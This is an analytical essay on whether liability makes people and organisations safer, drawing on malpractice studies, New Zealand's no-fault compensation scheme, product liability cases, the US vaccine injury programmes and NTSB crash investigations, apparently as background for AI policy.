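The best test of whether lawsuits make doctors more careful comes from the US military's health system, which Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). During the study period, active-duty service members could not sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their families could. Service members could sue if civilian doctors treated them, and many gained that right when the military closed hospitals on some bases and they moved to civilian care. Frakes and Gruber used these differences to separate the effect of legal immunity from the effect of the hospital or the patient.

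A study of military hospitals found that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent and did not measurably worsen patients' outcomes. Fear of lawsuits apparently led doctors to order extra care that did patients little good. The study has two main limits. The government, not the individual doctor, pays damages for malpractice in military hospitals, so doctors there faced a weaker threat than private doctors even when patients could sue. Most service members are also young and fit, so an error has to be serious before it shows up in death rates or return visits to hospital.

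In a 2020 review in the medical journal *JAMA*, Michelle Mello, Frakes and two colleagues examined 37 studies published since 1990 that compared the quality of care under higher and lower risks of liability. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with liability risk, and the other five found only limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Results on childbirth were more mixed, with nine studies finding no link and seven finding limited evidence of a link.

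These results are evidence against the idea that tougher malpractice law would make care safer. They are weaker evidence about the effects of abolishing it, because nearly all the studies compared American doctors who faced somewhat more liability with others who faced somewhat less. If a small amount of liability already produces most of the benefit, these comparisons would miss that benefit.

By contrast, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, compared five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not introduce caps. They used patient safety indicators, which use hospital records to count complications that good care can often prevent. Complications gradually became more common in the five states after the caps, including some kinds that rarely lead to lawsuits.

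One possible explanation is that hospitals spend less on safety in general when errors cost them less. Another is that something else was going wrong in those states, since a cap on damages should most affect the errors that patients sue over. Hospital staff also differ in how they code complications. Still, this study is good evidence that liability affects hospitals as organisations, even if individual doctors barely notice it.

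Malpractice law gives doctors only a weak incentive to take care, since very few negligent injuries lead to a claim. Most doctors also have insurance whose price does not depend on their own record, and many would try hard to avoid harming patients anyway. New York doctors in one survey rated the threat of liability 2.54 out of 5 on average as an influence on their standard of care, below continuing medical education at 3.73.

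Liability has had clearer effects where the law demands something specific. Patients nearly always win when a surgeon leaves an instrument inside them, and hospitals responded to these suits by tracking instruments with computers and counting them more strictly. In the mid-1980s, Harvard-affiliated hospitals developed a routine for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, largely because of the threat of lawsuits, and accidents fell sharply. Schwartz also cites Harvard researchers who studied New York hospitals and estimated that malpractice liability had reduced negligent injuries by about 30 per cent. One of them, Paul Weiler, had earlier called the effect "fairly modest". The estimate comes from comparing regions with different rates of claims, and those regions differ in other ways too.

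Evidence from New Zealand's hospitals is mostly anecdotal. The economist Patricia Danzon reported after a visit that informed observers believed standards had slipped. Margaret Vennell, a law academic who had helped to run the scheme, described doctors who left women with a precancerous condition of the cervix effectively untreated for research, and assumed that a working law of informed consent would have prevented it. But that research began at an Auckland hospital in 1966, when New Zealanders could still sue.

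### Employers

New Zealand's workplaces are dangerous by rich-country standards, and some people blame the bar on suing. In *State of a Thriving Nation*, a report for a business group that promotes workplace safety, Eaqub and Collins (2025) calculated that over five years New Zealand's rate of work deaths was 1.7 times Australia's and 6.5 times the United Kingdom's. The rate is higher in most industries, so farming and forestry do not explain the whole gap. In construction, 3.7 workers per 100,000 died each year in New Zealand and 2.4 in Australia. Eaqub and Collins list three likely causes: injured workers cannot bring civil cases, fewer workers belong to unions, and ACC spreads the cost of injuries so that an unsafe employer bears little of it.

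The comparison with Britain is shaky. The usual British figures leave out deaths on the road, at sea and in the air, and some deaths among the self-employed. The Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand research group, used the previous year's edition of the same report and put the ratio at four, which shows how easily the ratio changes.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive tried to make such comparisons fairer in *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026). It added work-related road deaths to the British count, removed commuting deaths from other countries' figures where it could, and adjusted for the size of the workforce and the mix of industries. It found that most countries had higher death rates than Britain, six had similar rates, and only the Netherlands had a lower one. It calls the results indicative. It compared each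 country only with Britain, so the results do not rank New Zealand against Australia or the Nordic countries. Britain is one of the safest places in the world to work, so even a country with an average death rate will compare badly with it.

Eaqub and Collins also chart figures from the International Labour Organization, in which all five Nordic countries have lower workplace death rates than New Zealand. One of them is Sweden, where no-fault insurance has largely replaced lawsuits against employers. The United States and Canada have higher rates than New Zealand, and most workers there cannot sue their employers either. In these figures, a bar on suing does not distinguish safer countries from more dangerous ones, though countries report deaths differently.

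A before-and-after study would be more useful, but the records do not allow one. McIntosh (1986), in *Accident Compensation as a Factor Influencing Managerial Perceptions and Behavior*, explains that the old figures left out self-employed people, including farmers, and injuries on the way to and from work. The new figures included both, which account for many of the deaths. The gap with Australia and Britain might have opened after 1974 or might be much older. It may also have other causes. RNZ reported in November 2025 that researchers at the Public Health Communication Centre blamed weak enforcement, low fines and employers' poor understanding of their legal duties.

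### Do rated premiums work?

New Zealand tried to give employers a financial reason to prevent injuries. In the early 1980s employers paid a levy set by industry, from $0.50 per $100 of wages for work such as accountancy to $5.00 for underground mining. Mining's injury rate was about 17 times that of finance and business services, a wider gap than in the levies, so safer industries partly subsidised dangerous ones. An employer's own record did not change its levy, but under the Safety Incentive Scheme an employer could get a bonus worth 12.5 per cent of its levy if its record was significantly better than expected for its industry.

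In 1982 the accident corporation paid 190 of these bonuses, worth $1,145,661 in total, or about $6,000 each. The total was less than 1 per cent of the levies that employers and the self-employed paid into the fund that year. A firm in a low-risk industry could have no accidents and still get no bonus, because it was expected to have none. McIntosh did not test whether the bonuses reduced accidents, and it would be hard to tell, because the firms that received them already had better records.

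Her survey asked managers at 38 organisations in seven high-risk industries to rate what influenced their decisions about safety, on a scale from 1 to 7. Government rules scored 5.21, employees' concerns 4.08 and accident compensation 3.77. Organisations that reported more influence from government rules had fewer accidents. Those that reported more influence from accident compensation had more accidents, perhaps because they dealt with the corporation more often. The survey was small, relied on managers' own accounts and had no comparison group in a country with lawsuits. But its results fit the view of the officials who reviewed the scheme in 1986. *A Commentary on the New Zealand Accident Compensation Scheme* (Klar, 1988) quotes their finding of "only weak financial incentives" for prevention.

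American workers' compensation is a better test of what stronger incentives can do. It pays injured workers without proof of fault and generally bars them from suing their employers, but larger employers' premiums depend heavily on their own claims. Moore and Viscusi compared work death rates in US states before and after the states raised benefits, which makes each injury more expensive for employers whose premiums depend on their claims. They inferred that workers' compensation cuts work deaths by about a third compared with having no employer liability at all.

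That estimate is an extrapolation. No state in Moore and Viscusi's data abolished employer liability, so they had to assume that the effect of raising benefits also holds for the much larger step from no scheme to a full one. States that raise benefits may also tighten safety rules around the same time. Even so, their result is the most encouraging one here for anyone who wants to take compensation out of the courts, because the employers in the study were responding to a no-fault system.

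Older studies of the switch from lawsuits to workers' compensation in the 1910s found opposite effects. Chelius found that work deaths fell, while Fishback, who mostly studied coal mining, found that accidents rose. A lawsuit makes the employer pay in full in the few cases that the worker wins, while workers' compensation makes the employer pay part of the cost of nearly every injury. Either system can create the stronger incentive to prevent accidents, depending on how many workers sue, how often they win and how generous the benefits are.

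Moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays, may also affect workers. Evans and Quigley report that in New Zealand manufacturing in 2000/01, employees had about 17,100 injuries per 100,000 workers and the self-employed about 5,500. They think the main reason is that time off costs self-employed people more. But some of the gap could also come from self-employed people who work through an injury, such as a sprained wrist, and never claim for it.

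### Companies that design products

The road and hospital studies are a poor guide to companies that design products. Unlike speeding drivers, managers who release a dangerous design do not usually risk their own lives. They choose the design deliberately and have time to consider it, whereas much bad driving and some bad medicine is a momentary lapse. Large manufacturers often carry much of their own liability risk instead of insuring it fully, and they have lawyers who know what a lawsuit could cost. These differences suggest that liability should influence these companies more than it influences drivers or doctors.

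Schwartz's interviews with risk managers, the staff who work to prevent accidents and handle claims, show how this happens inside an organisation. A supermarket chain charged the cost of each customer's injury to the store where it happened, and tied each store manager's bonus to the store's profit. The chain's risk manager told Schwartz that executives often turned down safety spending when the only argument for it was customers' goodwill, but usually approved it when he could show that it would have prevented a recent payout. After a jury awarded $78 million over a crash, Domino's Pizza dropped its thirty-minute delivery promise and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision.

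Surveys of manufacturers also suggest that liability leads some of them to make safer products. In 1987 the consulting firm Egon Zehnder interviewed 101 senior executives of the largest US public companies, and over half said that the threat of liability had led them to add safety features. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed risk managers at 232 large corporations, and about a third of these companies had made a product's design safer because of product liability. Only about 270 of the 2,000 chief executives in its follow-up survey replied. Of these, 35 per cent said that their actual experience of liability had led them to make products safer, and 36 per cent said that they had dropped product lines. The answers may be biased, because executives who dislike product liability have a reason to stress its drawbacks, and executives may be reluctant to admit to ignoring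 safety.

A more careful RAND study in 1983 found that liability had a smaller effect on safety. Its summary called product liability a powerful influence on design, but Schwartz reviewed its interviews with nine large manufacturers and concluded that liability had significantly improved design safety at only one. Regulation and reputation seemed to matter more at the others.

Liability has also clearly failed to deter some companies. Product liability was already expanding when A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured so many women that the company paid them $2.3 billion. Shiley learned of a flaw in its heart valve but did not redesign the valve or warn doctors, and the flaw eventually contributed to more than 300 deaths. In both cases the payouts came years after the decisions, when many patients already had the devices in their bodies.

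Fear of lawsuits can also keep useful products off the market. The maker of Bendectin, apparently the only effective drug for nausea in pregnancy, won almost every case alleging that the drug caused birth defects. It withdrew Bendectin anyway because defending the cases cost too much.

Only a few researchers have measured whether product liability changes how many people get hurt. Graham's analysis of US road deaths over 38 years did not show that product liability had greatly improved road safety. His case studies did show that verdicts had led carmakers to introduce some improvements sooner than they would have under market pressure alone. Road deaths depend on so much besides car design that a real improvement could easily go undetected in the totals.

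In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a 1994 US law that barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. They found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent after the law passed. They argue that pilots and owners flew somewhat less and took more precautions because they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer. The law applied only to planes designed long before, so the study does not measure how companies would design new products if nobody could sue them.

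## What do vaccine injury funds show about paying without proof of fault?

Since 1988, Americans who believe that a routine vaccine injured them have had to claim against the federal government before suing the manufacturer. They do not need to show that anyone did wrong, and a tax on vaccines pays for the awards. Because the programme covers a single kind of product, it is a closer guide to how a fund for one industry might work than New Zealand's scheme, which covers almost every kind of accident. Congress told the judges to decide most claims within 240 days, but a claim now takes two to three years on average. Although fault is no longer at issue, claimants and the government still argue about what caused the injury.

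### The lawsuits that led to the fund

In the 1970s and 1980s, many American parents blamed the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), for seizures and brain damage in their children. They filed nine lawsuits against the vaccine's manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), two of the three American manufacturers left the market as lawsuits increased, and the third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

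Lawsuits also served injured families poorly, because they were expensive and hard to win. Some parents were already refusing vaccines for their children, which worried health officials because vaccination stops outbreaks only when most people take part. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 to make compensation easier to get and to keep vaccine makers in the market.

Later research weakened the case against the DTP vaccine. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain disorder doctors had attributed to pertussis vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. An inquiry into how careful Lederle had been could not have revealed this. The families and the company disagreed mainly about what had caused the injuries, and a fund has to settle that question too.

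### How the programme decides a claim

A claimant files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. One of eight special masters, who act as judges in vaccine cases, decides the petition without a jury. The injury must have lasted more than six months, led to surgery in hospital or caused death.

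The main tool for deciding claims quickly is the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists vaccines, the injuries that the law presumes they cause, and how soon after vaccination each injury must begin. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research organisation KFF, the table covers 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine. Some injuries are listed for only one type, such as chronic arthritis for rubella vaccines, while shoulder injury is listed for 15.

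Guillain-Barré syndrome is a rare illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves. If a woman's symptoms begin between 3 and 42 days after a flu shot, she does not have to prove that the shot caused them. She wins unless the government proves that something else did. If they begin on day 50, she loses that presumption and must prove causation herself, as must anyone whose illness is not on the Vaccine Injury Table. In *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), a federal appeals court held that this requires a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in the patient, and timing that fits the theory. To win, she must persuade the special master who decides the claim that the vaccine more likely than not caused her illness. With or without the presumption, she does not have to show that the vaccine was badly designed, made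 or labelled.

Successful petitioners receive money for medical care, rehabilitation, special education and lost earning capacity. Awards for pain and suffering or for a death cannot exceed $250,000 (Jotwell, *Unpacking The Shortcomings Of The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, 2017). Congress set that limit in 1986 and has not raised it, although prices have roughly tripled since then. The fund usually pays petitioners' lawyers even if the petition fails, and the lawyers may not take a share of the award.

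Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. Until 1997 the rates depended partly on how much Congress expected each vaccine's injuries to cost, so the tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and 29 cents on a dose of polio vaccine. Under the flat rate, a company whose vaccine injures more people pays the same rate as a rival with a safer one. The fund has plenty of money, unlike New Zealand's. It held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and earned more that year from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million).

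### The limited route back to court

A petitioner who dislikes the result can reject it and sue the manufacturer, which New Zealand's bar on suing would not allow. But the 1986 Act removed most of the grounds for winning such a suit. A manufacturer that followed federal rules is generally protected from punitive damages and from claims that it failed to warn patients. The Act also bars claims over side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and accompanied by proper warnings. Lawyers disagreed for more than twenty years about whether families could still argue that the company should have designed a safer vaccine.

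Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in April 1992 when she began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot. She had more than 100 in the next month, and doctors later diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents filed a petition for compensation in April 1995. A month earlier, the government had removed residual seizure disorder from the list of injuries presumed to be caused by DTP, so they could no longer rely on that presumption. A special master rejected the claim in 2002 but awarded $126,800 for their lawyers' fees and costs. The family sued in 2005, alleging that the vaccine's design was defective.

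In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a company could always have avoided a side effect by using a different vaccine, so the word "unavoidable" in the Act would mean nothing if juries could question the design. The Act mentioned manufacture and warnings but not design, the third usual ground for product liability, and he took the omission as deliberate. He also doubted that companies would have returned to the market if they had to pay for the programme and still face lawsuits over design.

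Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have protected a company only where no feasible design could have prevented the injury without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. MM+M's *Pfizer vaccine ruling strengthens makers immunity to lawsuits* quotes her warning that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum". She argued that regulators decide whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell but do not make its manufacturer keep looking for a better one, and that few vaccines face enough competition to push manufacturers to improve them. Scalia replied that her test gave judges no way to decide how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would be too much. The majority also noted that the Act gave federal agencies the job of improving vaccine design.

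### What the figures show

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal agency that runs the vaccine injury programme, reports that people filed 30,096 petitions from 1988 to 1 August 2026. By then the programme had paid 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, and the rest were pending. It had spent about $5.6 billion, including about $650 million for petitioners' lawyers.

Payments and dismissals are evenly split overall, but the share of petitions that end in payment has risen sharply. KFF calculates that 28 per cent of petitions decided in the ten years to 2015 ended in payment, against 77 per cent in the next ten. Much of the difference comes from autism claims, which thousands of families filed in the early 2000s after reports, later found to be false, that vaccines could cause the condition. The special masters heard the evidence in a joint proceeding and found no link between vaccines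 and autism. They then dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, many of which had waited eight years or more. Excluding those two years, about half of the petitions decided in the earlier decade ended in payment.

The programme often pays without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Of the paid petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the government conceded 36 per cent, a judge decided 5 per cent, and the two sides settled the other 59 per cent without such a finding. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives similar figures. Between June 2024 and November 2025, the programme paid 1,452 of the 1,713 petitions it decided, and the government had conceded 592 of those it paid.

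HRSA estimates that the programme compensates about one person for every million doses distributed. This is not the rate of vaccine injury, because some people who settled were probably ill for other reasons and some injured people never claim. Unclaimed injuries were the larger problem in New Zealand's hospitals.

Payment rates vary greatly between vaccines. Of the flu vaccine petitions filed since 2006, 86 per cent ended in payment, compared with 25 per cent of HPV vaccine petitions. Flu petitions often involve injuries on the programme's injury table. Many HPV petitions alleged illnesses that are not on it, and some families filed mainly because the law required it before they could sue.

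Claims have also become smaller, so lawyers' fees take up a larger share of what the fund pays out. In 2015 the average award was about $400,000, and claimants' lawyers received 9 per cent of the money paid out. In 2025 the average was about $138,000 and the lawyers' share was 31 per cent. These shares are approximate, because fees and awards for the same case can fall in different years, and they leave out what the government spends on its own lawyers, doctors and judges. Although claimants do not have to prove fault, their lawyers' share alone is now not far below the total overheads that the Woodhouse commissioners condemned in New Zealand's old lawsuits.

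### Why claims became slow and adversarial

In the most detailed study of the programme's problems, *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), Stanford law professor Engstrom used nearly three decades of material to predict how "health courts", a proposed replacement for malpractice lawsuits, would perform. She concluded that features such as the programme's specialist judges and limited damages had largely failed to make decisions faster or more consistent.

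One of her explanations is that some questions about causation have no easy answer, even for a good judge. Suppose an illness strikes two people in every million during any six-week period, and a vaccine adds one more. The vaccine injured one of the three people who fall ill after vaccination, but their medical records may look exactly alike, so each has a one-in-three chance of being the injured person. None of them would be paid if the law required proof that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. If the table lists the illness, the fund pays all three, including two whom the vaccine never harmed. More evidence about the patients may not help, so officials writing the table have to choose between denying the injured person and paying the other two.

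For this reason, Engstrom calls aids such as the table a "double-edged sword". The table speeds up claims that fit it, but every change to an entry changes which claims fit, as the Bruesewitz family found. Engstrom also points to the work needed to separate injuries that the fund covers from similar illnesses that it does not. When a worker falls, a workers' compensation scheme usually only has to establish whether the fall happened at work, which is clear in most cases. Vaccine claims are more like the harder cases in these schemes, such as lung disease in a smoker who spent years working in a dusty factory.

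Her last explanation is that conflict is unavoidable in such a system. Someone has to protect the fund's money from weak claims, so government lawyers oppose petitioners, and both sides hire medical experts. Engstrom doubts that New Zealand's or Sweden's calmer experience would carry over to the United States. New Zealand had fewer than 100 arguably serious malpractice claims a year when it ended lawsuits, and Sweden compensated about ten malpractice victims a year before its reform. Both countries also provided more social services, which left their schemes less to pay for.

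Dorit Reiss, another law professor, argued in reply that the study does not support abolishing the programme (*"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP*, 2015). Her point is sound, because a slow fund may still be better for families than lawsuits in which they must prove both causation and a defect. Engstrom was mainly criticising the promise that a special tribunal would be quick.

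Some of the delay also comes from a shortage of special masters. The law allows only eight, while the average number of new petitions rose from 466 a year in the decade to 2014 to 1,238 a year since, or from about 58 to 155 per special master. Adding special masters would shorten the wait, but it would not make the medical questions easier.

### Two funds with harder tests

A second American programme shows that claimants who need not prove fault can still face a demanding test of causation. Congress created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program in 2005 for injuries from vaccines, drugs and devices used in a public health emergency, and it covers COVID-19 vaccines. Like the main programme, it pays without proof of fault and protects manufacturers from lawsuits. But agency staff decide the claims, with no judge, hearing or appeal to a court. Claimants must file within a year of receiving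 the product, pay their own lawyers, and usually prove a direct causal link with "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence. The programme does not pay for pain and suffering.

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that people had filed 14,760 claims with the CICP by 1 June 2026. Staff had decided 8,004 of them, found 149 of those (1.9 per cent) eligible and paid 90. The main vaccine programme paid 80 per cent of the petitions it decided in 2025.

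Most refusals were for procedural rather than medical reasons. Staff rejected 3,081 claims because medical records were missing and 2,673 because they arrived late. A lawyer could often prevent these problems, and the main programme pays for one. Among claims decided on the medical evidence, about 8 per cent succeeded, still far below the main programme's rate. This is partly because COVID-19 vaccines have no table of presumed injuries and partly because the evidence has to be stronger. The two programmes also attract different claims, so the gap does not reflect the rules alone.

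Successful claimants usually receive little. KFF reports that 60 of the first 81 payments were under $10,000, although one person with a clotting disorder after a COVID-19 vaccine received $5.9 million. The programme is working through its backlog. It had decided only a quarter of its claims by June 2024, according to *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. Two years later it had decided just over half.

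In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by families who said that officials required proof that a treatment was the only cause of death. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Defeats Lawsuit Over Covid-19 Injury Compensation Policy* (2026) explains that the families had not shown that the department had adopted such a final policy. This dispute was also about how much proof of causation a claimant needs.

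Britain has simplified the amount instead. Under a 1979 law, the government makes a single payment, raised to £120,000 in 2007, to people whom a vaccine has severely disabled. Officials therefore do not have to calculate lost earnings or future care, which takes up much of the effort in American cases. But claimants must show that the vaccine probably caused the disability, and they receive nothing unless an assessor rates it at 60 per cent or more. Recipients can still sue, and a group of claimants has taken AstraZeneca to court over its COVID-19 vaccine.

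### Who keeps vaccines safe?

Agencies separate from the compensation fund license vaccines and monitor their safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the trials before a vaccine goes on sale and inspects the factories. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. A report does not show that the vaccine caused the problem, so researchers investigate suspicious patterns by comparing how often the problem occurs in vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

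In 1999, this system revealed a serious problem with RotaShield, a vaccine against a severe stomach infection. Within a year of the vaccine's launch, VAERS had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies. The CDC told doctors to stop using the vaccine in July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. No award from the injury fund prompted the decision, and a fund that took two or three years to decide each claim would have been far too slow to do so.

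People can still learn from claims by reviewing them together. In 2010, doctors working for the programme published a review of 13 petitions from people with lasting shoulder pain after an injection. They concluded that staff had probably injected the vaccine too high on the arm and described how to avoid this. Thirteen separate lawsuits, settled confidentially, would probably not have revealed the pattern. However, most settled petitions add little to medical knowledge because nobody decides what caused the illness.

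The vaccine programme is poor evidence on deterrence. Every manufacturer received the same protection at once, so there is no comparison group, and the licensing rules stayed in force. Losing a licence or a CDC recommendation can cost a company nearly all of a vaccine's sales, which is a much stronger threat than the tax.

The history of the DTP vaccine gives some support to each side in *Bruesewitz*. Japan adopted a version with fewer side effects in 1981. American companies eventually switched too, even with the Act's protection, but US regulators did not license the new version for infants until 1996. Sotomayor's concern about slow improvement therefore seems reasonable. But the new version protects people for less time, so it is hard to say that the older design was defective. This fits Scalia's doubts about asking judges to compare designs.

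The incentive is even weaker for the people who give the injections. A pharmacy whose staff repeatedly inject too high on the arm pays nothing extra into the fund, because the tax falls on manufacturers. The programme's record is therefore reassuring only about companies that face strict licensing and constant monitoring, which few AI developers do.

### Who decides what is on the table?

Any change to the table can decide thousands of claims at once, so its contents are a political as well as a medical matter. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added shoulder injuries in 2017. In January 2021 it published a rule to remove them, arguing that poor injection technique caused them, not the vaccine. Under a new administration, HHS (2021) proposed in March to withdraw that rule before it took effect, and the injury stayed on the table. Removal would have made fault matter again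 for these patients, who would have had to sue whoever gave the injection.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary, wants much larger changes. In 2025 he called the main programme a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. KFF notes that he gave no evidence for these claims. He has argued that the programme should cover more injuries, including autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism. Advocates linked to him have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions.

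The fund would run out of money if the program presumed that vaccines cause autism. At $1 million for each child, its $4.66 billion would pay for about 4,700 awards. The CDC estimates that about one in 31 American eight-year-olds has autism, which is more than 100,000 children for each year of births. When HHS adds an injury to the table, people whose injuries began up to eight years earlier get two years to file. Many families would not claim, and some would miss the time limits, but awards to a small fraction of these children would empty the fund.

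Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that in July 2026 HHS was preparing to propose a table of presumed injuries for the emergency programme, which would make COVID-19 claims easier. The idea first appeared on the federal agenda in 2023, under President Biden, according to AMGA (2026), an association of medical groups. The table has a sounder basis than the autism proposal, since doctors accept that some COVID-19 vaccines can in rare cases cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle.

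Other proposals would change how officials collect evidence. CDC advisers have considered new diagnosis codes for COVID-19 vaccine injuries, which would take effect in October 2027 if approved, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC to Weigh Adding Covid-19 Vaccine Injury Medical Codes*. In October 2026 HHS opened a clinic to study patients who report problems after vaccination and proposed paying doctors for reports to VAERS, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Paying doctors could reveal injuries they now fail to report, but it could also raise the number of reports without any change in the number of injuries, as a similar payment seems to have done in New Zealand.

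Congress has considered smaller changes. One bill would have appointed more special masters, raised the caps in line with inflation and moved COVID-19 vaccines into the main programme, but it never advanced. Kennedy can change the tables of either programme without Congress. For the main programme, he must consult an expert commission, which has at least 90 days to respond, and then allow 180 days for public comment. The law for the emergency programme requires neither step.

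## How do transport safety boards learn from accidents?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes in the United States, but it does not pay victims, write safety rules or punish anyone. It is the best-known investigation board, and people who want to separate learning from liability often cite it as an example. Airlines seem to become safer after accidents, including accidents at other airlines. They learn less from near misses that look harmless, and the board cannot force anyone to take its advice. Both weaknesses mattered on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

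### From the crash site to the report

The NTSB always has a "go team" of specialists on call who can leave for a major accident at short notice. An investigator-in-charge leads the team, and each specialist heads a working group on one subject, such as engines or air traffic control. Staff at headquarters study the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder.

Much of the expertise in a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation comes from the organisations involved in the accident. Under its party system, the board invites the airline, the unions and the makers of the aircraft and engines to lend experts, who work under its investigators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, also takes part. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists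 from as many as a dozen parties.

The NTSB could not manage without outside experts such as manufacturers' engineers. Its *The Investigative Process* reports that the board handles about 1,200 aviation cases a year and 60 in other kinds of transport. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation, counted fewer than 100 investigators for the aviation cases. An engine maker's engineers also know the engine better than a government employee could.

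These companies have a conflict of interest because they expect lawsuits over the same crash, so the board does not accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives. Parties help gather the facts and may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board can punish a party that breaks its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that blew out of a 737 in flight, because a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters.

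RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the board, concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances but has inherent conflicts of interest, which can damage an investigation or appear to. The party system also favours companies over victims, because an airline's experts see the evidence from the first day, while the families' lawyers have to wait until the board publishes it.

The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. After staff draft a report on a major accident, the members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. The board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022) gives an average of 20 months for the 99 major reports of 2016 to 2020. The board can issue urgent recommendations sooner if a danger remains.

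By 2022 the US National Transportation Safety Board had made more than 15,000 recommendations to over 2,400 recipients, including regulators, companies and states. The recipients don't have to comply. The transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days but may refuse. The board's staff grade each response, keep asking for action and publicise refusals.

### Why the investigator is not the regulator

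In 1926, Congress first gave air crash investigations to the Commerce Department, which also regulated aviation and ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by. After Senator Bronson Cutting died in a 1935 airline crash, the department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids.

In 1967 Congress created the Department of Transportation and placed the new safety board inside it for administrative purposes. In 1974 it made the board a fully separate agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains that the department runs and regulates so much of the transport system that an accident may expose the department's own failings.

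A 1974 crash showed how much harm a regulator could do by ignoring the US National Transportation Safety Board. In June 1972 a badly latched cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door and to the cabin floor, which had partly collapsed. The Federal Aviation Administration did not order them but accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to improve the latch. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

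If Congress had given the National Transportation Safety Board power to issue orders, the board would have had to investigate accidents under its own rules and weigh the cost of those rules. The FAA must consider what a rule will cost airlines and passengers, while the board can recommend whatever would make travel safer. Some of the FAA's refusals to adopt the board's recommendations are therefore reasonable, but nobody can be sure which ones until something goes wrong.

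Investigation is not completely separate from punishment either. The board hears appeals from pilots and mariners against the loss of their licences, although the judges who decide these appeals work separately from its investigators.

### Prevention as the only aim

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs civil aviation, makes preventing future accidents the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Countries must follow the annex's standards or formally declare where they differ. They may still prosecute or sue people over a crash, but separately from the safety investigation.

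American regulations are similar. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations are fact-finding proceedings without opposing sides, and their purpose is not to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. The board's finding of "probable cause" has no legal effect, even though it often names an organisation and describes what it did wrong.

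Congress also barred the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Courts and the board's own rules apply this ban to the board's conclusions but not to the facts its investigators collected. A family suing an airline could show the jury the recorder data and maintenance records but could not tell the jury that the board had blamed poor maintenance. Investigators may testify about what they found but not about what they think caused the crash.

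The rule makes it less risky for companies to lend the board their experts, and it stops a vote by five officials from deciding a trial. It protects companies less than it appears to, because lawyers can read the report and hire experts to reach the same conclusions. People also disagree about whether learning needs this kind of legal protection.

### Confidential reports

The board mostly learns from accidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA funds, is meant to find dangers before they cause accidents.

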